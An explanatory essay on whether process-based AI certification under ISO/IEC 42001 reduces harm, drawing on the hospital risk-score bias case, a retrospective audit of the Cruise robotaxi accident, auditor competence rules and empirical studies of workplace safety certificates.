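# When Process-Based AI Certification Reduces Risk and When It Only Produces Documents

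## What a process certificate checks

A process certificate is a statement by an outside body that an organisation follows a required set of procedures. Factories have held such certificates for quality and environmental management for decades, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence can now seek one under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Some governments ask for a related document, the impact assessment, which an organisation normally writes before it deploys a system. It describes whom the system may harm and what the organisation will do about that. Both documents are evidence that somebody worked through a list of topics. This is at most indirect evidence that the system is safe, and how strong it is remains disputed.

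### Who certifies whom

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of the standards but issues no certificates. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The client chooses this certification body, which is often a commercial firm. An accreditation body may formally recognise that the certification body is competent and works to international standards. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable.

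A process certificate usually concerns a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to handle a matter such as safety, privacy or AI risk. This differs from product testing, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as determining one or more characteristics of an object, usually in a laboratory. A crash test shows how a car performs in a collision, while an audit of the carmaker's quality system shows how the company runs its factory, and a buyer may infer something about the car from that. With AI, a tester would run the system on a set of cases and count the errors, while a process auditor would check that the company has a rule requiring such tests, that someone is responsible for them, and that the records exist.

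There are still decent reasons to certify the process. One audit can cover many products, and a certificate may remain valid while a company replaces an AI model several times. The drawback is that the assessor (anyone who judges an organisation or system against requirements) has a less direct view of the harm. Another difficulty is particular to a young field. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profits, notes that some early drafts of AI management standards deliberately left "responsible" development undefined. They standardised how a company makes and carries out decisions, but did not specify whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit.

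### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certification bodies, sets the rules for the audit. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a clause-by-clause summary by the American accreditation body IAS, describes the audit sequence.

In its application, the client names the standard it wants to meet, the sites and activities the certificate should cover, its legal obligations, any outsourced work, and any consultant who helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it can do the job, works out how long the audit will take, and picks a team. The client learns the auditors' names beforehand and may object to any of them. If the auditors lack technical knowledge, they can bring in a technical expert to supplement the team. The client and certification body agree on the expert's role in advance, an auditor must accompany the expert, and the expert's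 hours do not count towards the required audit time.

Stage 1 is largely a document review. The auditors read the client's policies and procedures, and check whether its staff understand the standard and whether it is carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They warn the client of weak spots that could become formal findings later. Stage 2 takes place on site, where the auditors interview staff, watch work being done and pull records to judge whether the system operates as written and is effective. They look at only a sample, and must state this in a disclaimer in their report.

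When a client fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. The auditor is not allowed to suggest the cause or the remedy. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The client must correct major nonconformities before it can receive a certificate, but only needs a plan for correcting minor ones. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

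The certificate runs for three years. Auditors make a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year. They need not check the whole system, but they always review complaints, internal audits, recent changes and the previous findings. In the third year, before the certificate expires, they do a recertification audit and the cycle starts again. The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The procedure varies little with the subject. *Description of the certification process* (2025), by the German certification body TÜV NORD CERT, covers a dozen schemes in just five pages, including energy management, bribery prevention and medical devices.

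The rules require more than orderly documents, since stage 2 must assess whether the management system is effective. Effective here means that the client can reasonably expect to reach its own stated objectives, and the audit criteria include procedures that the client wrote itself. An auditor can record a nonconformity only against a requirement. An auditor who notices a hazard that neither the standard nor the client's procedures address can raise it as an opportunity for improvement, and must alert the client if the danger looks immediate and significant, but has no grounds for withholding the certificate. The audit also does not determine whether the client obeys the law. The standard contains a note that a certification audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit".

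### Coverage and adequacy

Coverage is the extent to which an organisation has assessed and documented every required topic. An assessor can establish it by checking the organisation's file against a list of those topics. Adequacy is whether the assessment of a topic was good enough to find and reduce the real risks, and to judge it the assessor has to know what a good assessment would look like.

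An algorithm used in American health care shows how much the two can differ. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for extra-care programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

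This product could truthfully have passed a fairness checklist that covered the use of race, accuracy across groups, independent review and human oversight. The developer left race out of the algorithm. Its forecasts of medical spending were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one. Doctors looked at the output for the patients referred to them.

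The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the developer had built the algorithm to predict medical cost as a stand-in for medical need. Someone who knew American health care would have had reason to question that choice, because researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients incur lower costs than equally ill White patients. In this sample, the difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers of transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation that removed this difference in illness, the Black share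 of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Experts had looked at the algorithm and missed the problem. The actuaries knew health insurance, but they too measured accuracy by cost. The doctors knew medicine, but they made their decisions patient by patient; the group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, when a random draw at the same scores would have produced 18.3%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later paper on the case, suggests that compliance teams may have lacked a grounding in fairness metrics. That explanation seems incomplete. One standard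 metric is calibration, which tests whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, and a team that applied it to the algorithm's own target would have found almost nothing wrong. To find the problem, somebody had to ask whether spending measures need, and then obtain health records to check. Domain expertise, meaning working knowledge of the technology, the field where people use it, or the hazard, as distinct from skill in auditing, makes people more likely to ask that question but does not give them the records.

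### Signal, improvement and fault-finding

Certified firms may be safer than uncertified ones for different reasons. The certificate may only be a signal that safer firms obtain more often, in which case the difference in safety existed before certification and is a selection effect. Certification may also cause improvement, because a firm that wants to pass trains its staff and writes the procedures it lacked. Or an assessor may find a hazard that the firm had overlooked, which the firm then fixes.

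Improvement and repair are both treatment effects, changes that certification itself causes, but repair requires a more capable assessor. A firm may improve its processes to prepare for a visit from a mediocre auditor, but that auditor is unlikely to find problems the firm has missed. Researchers have tried to separate selection from treatment for older safety and environmental certificates, where they can count injuries and emissions.

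A certificate that serves only as a signal is enough for a buyer choosing between two suppliers. It helps a regulator who wants the whole industry to become safer only if it keeps failing firms out of the market or sends their customers elsewhere.

A certificate is stronger evidence that a firm is safe the more often safe firms pass the audit relative to unsafe ones. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 hypothetical firms are safe, and that an assessor passes 95% of the safe firms and 90% of the unsafe ones. Then 665 safe firms and 270 unsafe firms receive certificates. A buyer can put the chance that a certified firm is safe at 665 out of 935, or 71%, compared with 70% for a firm whose audit result is unknown. If a better assessor passes the same 95% of safe firms but only 40% of the unsafe ones, only 120 unsafe firms receive certificates, and the chance that a certified firm is safe rises to 85%.

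In general, if *s* is the share of firms that are safe, *a* the pass rate of safe firms and *b* the pass rate of unsafe ones, then

P(safe | certificate) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

The certificate multiplies the odds that a firm is safe by *a*/*b*. That ratio is 1.06 for the lenient assessor and about 2.4 for the better one. A failed audit is also more informative when it comes from the better assessor. A firm that the lenient assessor fails still has a 54% chance of being safe, compared with 16% for one that the better assessor fails. An audit that checks only coverage is likely to have a ratio close to 1, because a careless firm can fill in a form, or pay someone to do it, about as well as a careful one.

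These figures assume that every firm applies. If half of the unsafe firms stay away, because of the cost or for fear of what an auditor might see, the chance that a certified firm is safe rises to 83%, even with the lenient assessor. If instead half of the safe firms stay away, because their reputation is already good enough, the chance falls to 55%, and a certified firm is less likely to be safe than one picked at random.

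| Invented case, per 1,000 firms | Safe firms certified | Unsafe firms certified | Chance that a certified firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient assessor, all firms apply | 665 | 270 | 71% |
| Better assessor, all firms apply | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| Lenient assessor, half of the unsafe firms stay away | 665 | 135 | 83% |
| Lenient assessor, half of the safe firms stay away | about 333 | 270 | 55% |

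The figures also show why simply comparing certified with uncertified firms is weak evidence of whether certification reduces risk. Certification did not make any firm safer in any of these cases.

### Decoupling and the audit society

A firm may also hold the certificate, or the policy, while its daily practice stays the same. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures partly because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But general rules often fit particular work badly, so organisations keep the formal structure and let the work depart from it. Close inspection would expose the gap, so inspection tends to become ceremonial, and accrediting agencies are among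 those who accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find it hard to judge the output, as with schools, and less in factories whose customers can examine the goods. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, and noted that people inside a decoupled organisation may work hard and in good faith to make things come out right. They took no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall, and they offered propositions to test without measuring how often decoupling happens.

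Twenty years later the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the inspectors in *The Audit Society*. Since the early 1980s auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Power argued that this growth answered a political demand for accountability more than any proof that audits work, and that auditors coped by checking an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations then reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. Power later extended the argument to corporate risk management, where risks that were easy to audit got more attention than difficult and complex ones, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The book has weaknesses that critics raised and Power (2024) takes up in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*. It relied heavily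 on Britain and offered no theory of the mechanism by which the effects persist. It also tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they already show the result in question, so its examples of hollow audits cannot establish what share of audits are hollow.

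## ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate for AI management systems

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with European law and American guidance, describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. Organisations of any size can apply for a certificate if they provide or use products containing AI. BSI (2025), the British national standards body, which also sells certification, names the accountancy firm KPMG Australia among the businesses it has certified. ISO charges for the document. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is an identical national edition, and CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO's 2023 text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026.

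### Requirements and controls

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO's management system standards for quality, safety, security and privacy, so it includes the usual requirements for a policy, objectives, resources, internal audits and management reviews. Clause 4 requires an organisation to consider what its AI systems are for, determine its own role (as developer, provider or customer, for example), set the boundaries of the management system and decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. Clause 5 requires top management to establish an AI policy and to assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance.

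Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific requirements. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then designs a risk assessment process that would give "consistent, valid and comparable results" if repeated. Staff identify risks, assess the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where that makes sense, and compare the results with the criteria.

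The organisation sets its own risk criteria. Dhiman points out that the definition of unacceptable or high risk has to come from the context, from a contract or, in the European Union, from the law. A company could therefore correctly identify a serious harm, judge it acceptable and still conform, provided that no outside requirement forbids this and the designated managers approve the remaining risk.

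The organisation chooses controls to reduce the risks it does not accept. A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as a policy, process or device, and the standard includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, by Dhiman's count. They include controls on the AI policy, the allocation of roles, the resources for AI and the assessment of impacts. The organisation decides which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds its own where the annex lacks one it needs.

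A company lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It may, for example, exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it. A company that overlooked a hazard could therefore cite its own faulty assessment to justify leaving out the control, and an auditor would have to question the assessment to catch the omission.

The statement matters to anyone who relies on the certificate because two certified companies may have quite different controls. The certificate must show which version of the statement it is based on. To read the statement, a customer has to ask the company, which makes its controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

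### The impact assessment, from text to evidence

Clause 6.1.4, on the AI system impact assessment, deals most directly with harm to people outside the company. The organisation must define a process for assessing how developing, providing or using AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must determine the potential consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, given the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. It may share the result with outsiders, but the clause does not require this. Dhiman describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact, but the clause contains no such threshold.

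ISO published separate guidance on carrying out these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. In its summary, ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after deployment, and updating the assessment as needed. Auditors have limited power to enforce this advice. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces the audit rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for certification bodies. Under these rules, an auditor judges the client against ISO/IEC 42001, the client's own procedures, and any other relevant documents the certification body adds. An auditor therefore cannot record a nonconformity when a company ignores ISO/IEC 42005, unless the certification body has added it or the company had promised to follow it.

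Suppose that the developer of the American hospital algorithm, which ranked patients by predicted cost, had applied for this certificate. In stage 1 the auditors would read its required documents, including its procedure for impact assessments, and plan the second visit. In stage 2 they would choose a sample of products and ask for the completed impact assessments. They would check that each one covered deployment, intended use and misuse, and look for its findings in the risk assessment. They would probably interview the person who wrote it and the manager who accepted the remaining risk. If the developer's procedure called for an assessment before release, they would check that the assessment was dated before the release. The rules require auditors to use interviews, observation and records, and allow other methods, but do not require anyone to run the algorithm.

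The developer would receive a nonconformity if it had no procedure, skipped the assessment for a product the procedure covered, left foreseeable misuse out of the assessment, or did not consider its findings in the risk assessment. The auditors would probably grade missing assessments for many products as a major nonconformity and a gap in one document as a minor one.

An assessment could also address every point and still be poor. The developer might have noted that the product could affect racial groups differently, then given the same true but incomplete assurances that would have satisfied a fairness checklist. Clause 6.1.4 does not specify how much evidence an assessment needs or whom its authors must consult. Clause 7.2 requires competent staff, but the company decides what competence the work requires.

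An auditor who knew American health care might still object. The clause requires the company to determine the consequences, and a company that has missed the main one has arguably not done so. Clause 6.1.2 also calls for valid results. ISO/IEC 42006, the newer standard for auditors of AI management systems, goes further than the general audit rules by making it an objective of the audit to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment. The text therefore allows the auditor to judge adequacy.

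The auditor would have to support that judgment with objective evidence, which in the hospital case was in patients' health records. Before an audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body concludes that it can audit the management system adequately without the material, the audit goes ahead; otherwise, the client must first arrange access. An audit team could follow these rules and still never see the data that would reveal the bias.

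### What the certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that auditors sampled evidence about an organisation's management system and found that the system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The general rules for management-system certificates also prohibit the holder from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

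*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), which studies AI that controls physical machines such as vehicles and robots, states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Dhiman likewise writes that the certificate covers the organisation's processes and not any specific system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) adds that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act. These claims are interpretations of the text rather than experimental findings, and the text supports them.

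Autischer and colleagues also examined an AI system itself, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The system was a model that recognises emotions in faces, which an art installation had used to change a film's plot according to the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the model and found that its data contained too little information on race and age to check fairness adequately. Technical tests revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, which they then fixed. The team was both developer and assessor and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so this is not independent evidence that the improved model is safe. But an auditor of management systems would normally learn of such defects only if the company had already run the tests and kept the results.

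A certificate may also cover less than the name on it suggests. The standard allows part of a larger entity to count as the "organisation", so a large AI developer could certify only one division or service. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by requiring the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Anyone can ask the certification body for the scope and location of a client's certificate, though the client can sometimes have access restricted, such as for security reasons.

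Lawmakers have sometimes treated the standard as more than paperwork. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001, together with a risk framework from the American standards institute NIST, as a basis for a legal defence. Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The certificate can also be used in a separate certification of AI products, which the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 mentions as a way to avoid testing the same thing twice.

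### The Cruise robotaxi

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath. Its software had not kept an adequate record of where the pedestrian was, and its control logic produced an unsafe response to a situation the designers had not anticipated. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over. Investigators later also found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated about and reported the accident.

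ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months later, so Cruise could not have held the certificate at the time. Surve and colleagues later used the public record to assess the company against the standard. They had divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each question, a person reads the evidence and judges how far the organisation meets the requirement and how serious a failure would be. Fixed rules then turn these judgments into a finding, such as conformity or a major nonconformity.

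CEDAR-42001 keeps this finding and adds four pieces of information. It assigns the question either to governance or to one of seven layers of the machine, including sensing, decision-making and human supervision. It rates the maturity of the company's practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including monitoring and improvement. It also sets a maturity target that rises with the potential harm, and it recommends an action.

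The public record on Cruise was enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities and one was a conformity. An ordinary conformity audit with this evidence would therefore have found many faults, but it would not have shown where each one lay in the system or what kind of repair it needed. Surve and colleagues give the example of two major nonconformities, one under the clause on communication for what Cruise disclosed, and one under the clause on operational control for the pullover itself. A conformity audit gives both the same grade, but the disclosure problem requires clearer accountability and a check for omissions, while the pullover requires engineers to validate the control logic and make the car stay still when in doubt. Other findings concerned the car's perception and whether remote staff had the time and authority to prevent it from moving again.

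The advantage over a normal audit is probably smaller than this comparison implies. Auditors have to describe the evidence for every nonconformity, and an engineer who read the two findings would easily tell a disclosure from a driving manoeuvre. The method would be more useful to a manager with dozens of findings to sort.

Surve and colleagues do not claim that their method would have predicted the accident. They used the same public reports to score Cruise and to interpret the scores, and accident reports mostly describe what went wrong, whereas a certification audit has to find problems before an accident. An auditor who visited Cruise in the summer of 2023 might have found a documented pullover procedure, approved by a manager and tested against the company's own criteria. The auditor would have needed to imagine a person trapped under the car to object to it. The 159 questions come from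 clauses that apply to any organisation, so that scenario would have had to come from someone's knowledge of road accidents.

Surve and colleagues also tested the method on a complete set of evidence they wrote for Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots. It had a sound emergency stop and validated stopping distances, but nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and the network that carried stop commands was outside the scope of its management system. Of the 159 answers, 143 (90%) were conforming. Surve and colleagues averaged the scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers, and called an average of at least 2.5 out of 4 "high assurance". Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34%) reached that level. Under four alternative definitions, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

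These percentages do not measure how common weak but conforming practices are in real companies, because the researchers invented the company, scored it and chose the thresholds. Meridian had seven major nonconformities across governance, sensing, communication and decision-making, and would have had to correct them all before receiving a certificate. So a conformity audit can find technical weaknesses when the assessor has a full file and knows what to look for. Surve and colleagues did not check whether different assessors would score the same evidence the same way.

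### Who may audit

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. BSI calls it the first international standard for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. For about a year and a half before that, companies could obtain a certificate even though no international standard set out what its auditors needed to know about AI. Auditors were covered only by the general rule that a certification body must use people with appropriate knowledge. BSI promoted the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, citing a shortage of qualified auditors and the hundreds of British firms that sell AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. BSI sells certificates and so gains from rules that keep out less qualified competitors, but its concern may still be well founded.

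ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the full standard, which includes an annex on how long an audit must take. The competence rules are in the standard's free sample and in NABCB's form. They consist of generic requirements, specific requirements and rules on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge.

Under the generic requirements, the certification body itself defines what people in each role must know, and in what depth. It also sets criteria for each "technical area" that a client's certificate covers, which can be a type of AI (such as image recognition), a use (such as health care), or a combination of the two. The specific requirements list the subjects that the certification body must include. Some are required of every auditor, while others only need to be known by someone on the team.

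| Subject | Every auditor | Somebody on the team |
|---|---|---|
| AI | General concepts, terminology and life cycle, and the skill to apply knowledge of AI | Algorithms, machine learning and data science |
| Harm | No separate requirement | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard itself | All Annex A controls and how organisations implement them |
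| The client's sector | General terminology, processes, technologies and risks, and relevant practices | Codes of conduct and good practice on trustworthy AI in that industry |
| The activity under audit | No separate requirement | Its technical aspects |

Every auditor must therefore know something about both AI and the client's field. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the client's management system. Together, these requirements cover all three parts of domain expertise (the technology, the field and the hazard), which goes beyond knowing how to audit.

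The rules require more proof of experience in computing than in the client's field. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one further year of work on AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes the auditing of AI management systems. Within the past five years, they must have spent ten days on audits, or completed three audits, of any management system. There is no minimum period of work in the client's sector. A former database administrator with a degree, a year on an AI project, the training course and three recent information security audits could meet these minimums and audit the maker of a hospital algorithm. The certification body would still have to be satisfied that this person knew the general risks of the health sector. But it chooses how deep that knowledge must be,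 so the auditor might not have to know about the long-known gap in spending between equally ill Black and White patients.

Experience with AI audits is also scarce among team leaders. A team leader is supposed to have trained under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few such people existed in 2025, the standard allows information security audits to count in place of the AI audits for up to two years after its year of publication.

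The requirements are lighter in some places for staff outside the audit team. The staff who review the application decide which skills the audit needs, who will do it and how long it will take. They must know the general terminology and risks of the client's sector, but they are not required to know about impact assessment, bias or the client's products. If they underestimate the expertise a case needs, the auditors they send may not notice either. The person who makes the final decision on the certificate needs no work experience in AI, as long as another employee with that experience has reviewed the audit report.

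An accreditation body can check whether the certification body follows these rules. The first step is a document review, as NABCB's form shows. The certification body lists the document that addresses each clause, and the accreditation body's assessors mark compliance as yes or no and add comments. From these documents, assessors can more easily establish whether a certification body has criteria for health-care knowledge than whether those criteria are good.

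ISO/IEC 42006 also includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. A certification body may not outsource the certification audit, carry out internal audits for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients, or advise them on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The client still chooses the certification body.

### The case for a management system

Defenders of management systems argue that a company without clear responsibilities and records is unlikely to keep its products safe for long, however good its engineers are. They can hold this view and still concede that the certificate does not show a product to be safe. In a survey that BSI commissioned in 2025, only 22% of business leaders reported an established AI governance programme. Many of the other companies would have to set up a programme for the first time to prepare for a certificate.

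A company that meets the standard has to decide who is responsible. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk. After an accident, they cannot easily claim that nobody was responsible for the decision. In the hospital case, a manager would at least have had to approve a document about the algorithm's effects on patients, and might have asked why the algorithm predicted cost.

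The arrangements also outlast the people who made them. The company must keep evidence of its staff's competence, plan changes to the management system and document its risk assessment process. A new safety manager can then find out which controls the company chose, and why it rejected others. The art installation had no such continuity. Autischer and colleagues had identified shortcomings in its emotion recognition software in earlier work, but nobody was developing the software any more, so they had to rebuild the model themselves before they could correct the defects.

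Records also make later checks possible, including by people with more expertise than the original auditors. The Cruise study could not answer 108 of its 159 questions because the public record did not contain enough evidence. An investigator with access to the files of a company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 could probably have answered many more. This only helps if the records are truthful and someone with the right knowledge can see them. The certification body must normally keep what it learns about a client confidential, so an outside researcher or an injured person may still have no access to the records.

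A more technical standard would also have drawbacks. ISO/IEC 42001 covers both banks that buy a chatbot and companies that build robots, and no single set of tests would suit them all. AI models change quickly, and some continue to change during use, so a test result can go out of date sooner than a procedure for repeating the test. This is a good reason to require a management system, but the system is not enough by itself, because the procedure protects people only if the company chooses the right test and acts on the result.

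If these arguments are right, certified companies should have fewer or less serious incidents than they would have had without the certificate. None of the three papers from 2026 tests this prediction. Surve and colleagues state that they have not shown that their own method prevents incidents, and Dhiman's comparison and the experiment by Autischer and colleagues address other questions. The record is also short, since a company certified early in 2024 will not complete its first three-year cycle until early 2027. A useful study would need incident data from before and after certification, and a comparison group of similar companies that did not apply.

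## Workplace safety and environmental certificates compared with injuries and pollution

Researchers have done this kind of study on workplace safety certificates because employers, insurers and governments already count injuries. Most of the studies concern OHSAS 18001, a standard for safety management systems that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. To be certified, a company has to identify hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well they work. ISO published a successor, ISO 45001, in 2018, and certified companies had three years to switch, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia hosted by the European Union's workplace safety agency. Neither standard requires a particular injury rate, and the AI standard also sets no target for outcomes.

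### American workplaces before and after certification

The best evidence that such a certificate reduces harm comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links certification records for 1995 to 2016 to the injury figures that individual workplaces reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The certification records came from some of the world's largest certification bodies.

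Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, described an earlier draft of the study in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast episode from LRQA, a company that sells certification. Ten certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certificates. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to respond. The data are for single sites, so the researchers could look at the certified factory itself. Some earlier studies had figures only for whole companies, parts of which might have no certificate.

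Safer sites were more likely to seek the certificate. In the draft, each additional case of injury or illness at a site was associated with 21% lower odds of obtaining the certificate within the next two years. Each additional case that caused lost work time was associated with 36% lower odds.

Viswanathan and colleagues used two methods to adjust for this earlier difference in safety. Propensity score matching uses a site's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to seek certification, then pairs each certified site with uncertified sites that were about equally likely to seek it. A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much each group changed over the same period, and the difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the certificate.

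Suppose the injury rate falls from 5.0 to 3.6 per 100 workers at certified sites and from 6.0 to 5.4 at uncertified sites. The certified sites end up with a rate one-third lower than the uncertified sites, but their rate was already one-sixth lower at the start, which is the selection effect. The rate fell to 72% of its starting level at certified sites and to 90% at uncertified sites, so the estimated treatment effect is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, or a 20% reduction.

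The study estimated a 20% reduction in the total number of injury and illness cases, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties. In the draft, the estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to show whether they fell.

This design looks only at changes, so a site that has always been safer, for example because it makes a less dangerous product, does not distort the result. Neither does a recession or a new federal rule that affects both groups equally. But the design cannot separate the effect of the certificate from that of another change at the same site at about the same time. If a new plant manager installed machine guards and applied for OHSAS 18001 in the same year, the estimated effect of the certificate would include the effect of the guards. The injury figures also come from employers, so a site would look safer if its employer became more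 reluctant to record injuries after certification.

Cottam also pointed out that the study does not show how the standard changes the way people work. The auditors may have found hazards that the sites had missed, or the sites may have fixed everything themselves before the auditors arrived. Even if the 20% is real, it does not show whether a more knowledgeable auditor would have increased it.

### Danish workplaces that were already safer

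Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues reached a different result the same year in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (2024). They used Danish insurance records from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower than that of the matched workplaces two years before certification, and three years after certification it was 15% lower, which is practically the same. The researchers also found no decrease when they counted all reportable accidents.

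Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces may choose to certify, or that workplaces may improve while they prepare for the certificate. In the second case, certification does reduce accidents, but a comparison that starts two years before the audit misses the benefit. Measuring it would require accident data from before the company decided to apply, and researchers rarely know that date.

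The Danish estimates are also fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 3% to 25% fewer severe accidents, so a modest further improvement could have gone undetected.

Danish law may be another reason for the difference. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) explains that certified workplaces were exempt from visits by the labour inspectorate, while uncertified workplaces remained open to inspection. The Danish study therefore compared private audits with the possibility of a government visit. If inspections prevent accidents, finding no difference would mean that the audits were about as good at preventing them. Denmark also requires every employer to assess workplace risks, so the certificate had less to add. Neither study tested these explanations.

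### Riskier sectors, safer firms in Spain

At first sight, the largest Spanish study is much less favourable to OHSAS 18001. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified, about accidents over the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
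|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is weak evidence that certified firms are deadlier. The table averages the rates of individual firms, so one death in a firm with five employees counts as 200 deaths per 1,000. That death adds about 0.1 to the average of the 1,898 certified firms, and six such deaths would account for the certified firms' entire average. The significance test ranks the firms, and since the great majority must have had no deaths, it mainly compares how many firms had at least one. Certified firms were larger on average, and a larger firm is more likely to have at least one death even if each of its workers is just as safe.

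Firms in dangerous sectors were also certified more often. About 45% of construction firms in the sample had the certificate, and construction had 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29% had it, and there were 18 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. Across 51 narrower sectors, the share of certified firms rose with the rates of minor and serious accidents (both correlations were about 0.6). Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues argue that firms in dangerous industries use the certificate to gain legitimacy, because customers, regulators and the public watch them more closely and a certificate is a recognised way to reassure them.

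This is compatible with the American finding that safer sites seek certification. Building companies may seek it because construction is dangerous, and those that do may be the more careful ones. In Spanish construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 in uncertified firms. In the chemical industry, the figures were 42 and 77. Controlling for sector increased the association between certification and fewer minor accidents by about half and made it statistically significant, but it remained tiny. Sector, size and certification together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents between firms.

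These findings do not establish causation in either direction. The survey observed each firm only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the careful building companies were already careful before they certified. Their size may also explain part of the gap, because larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee.

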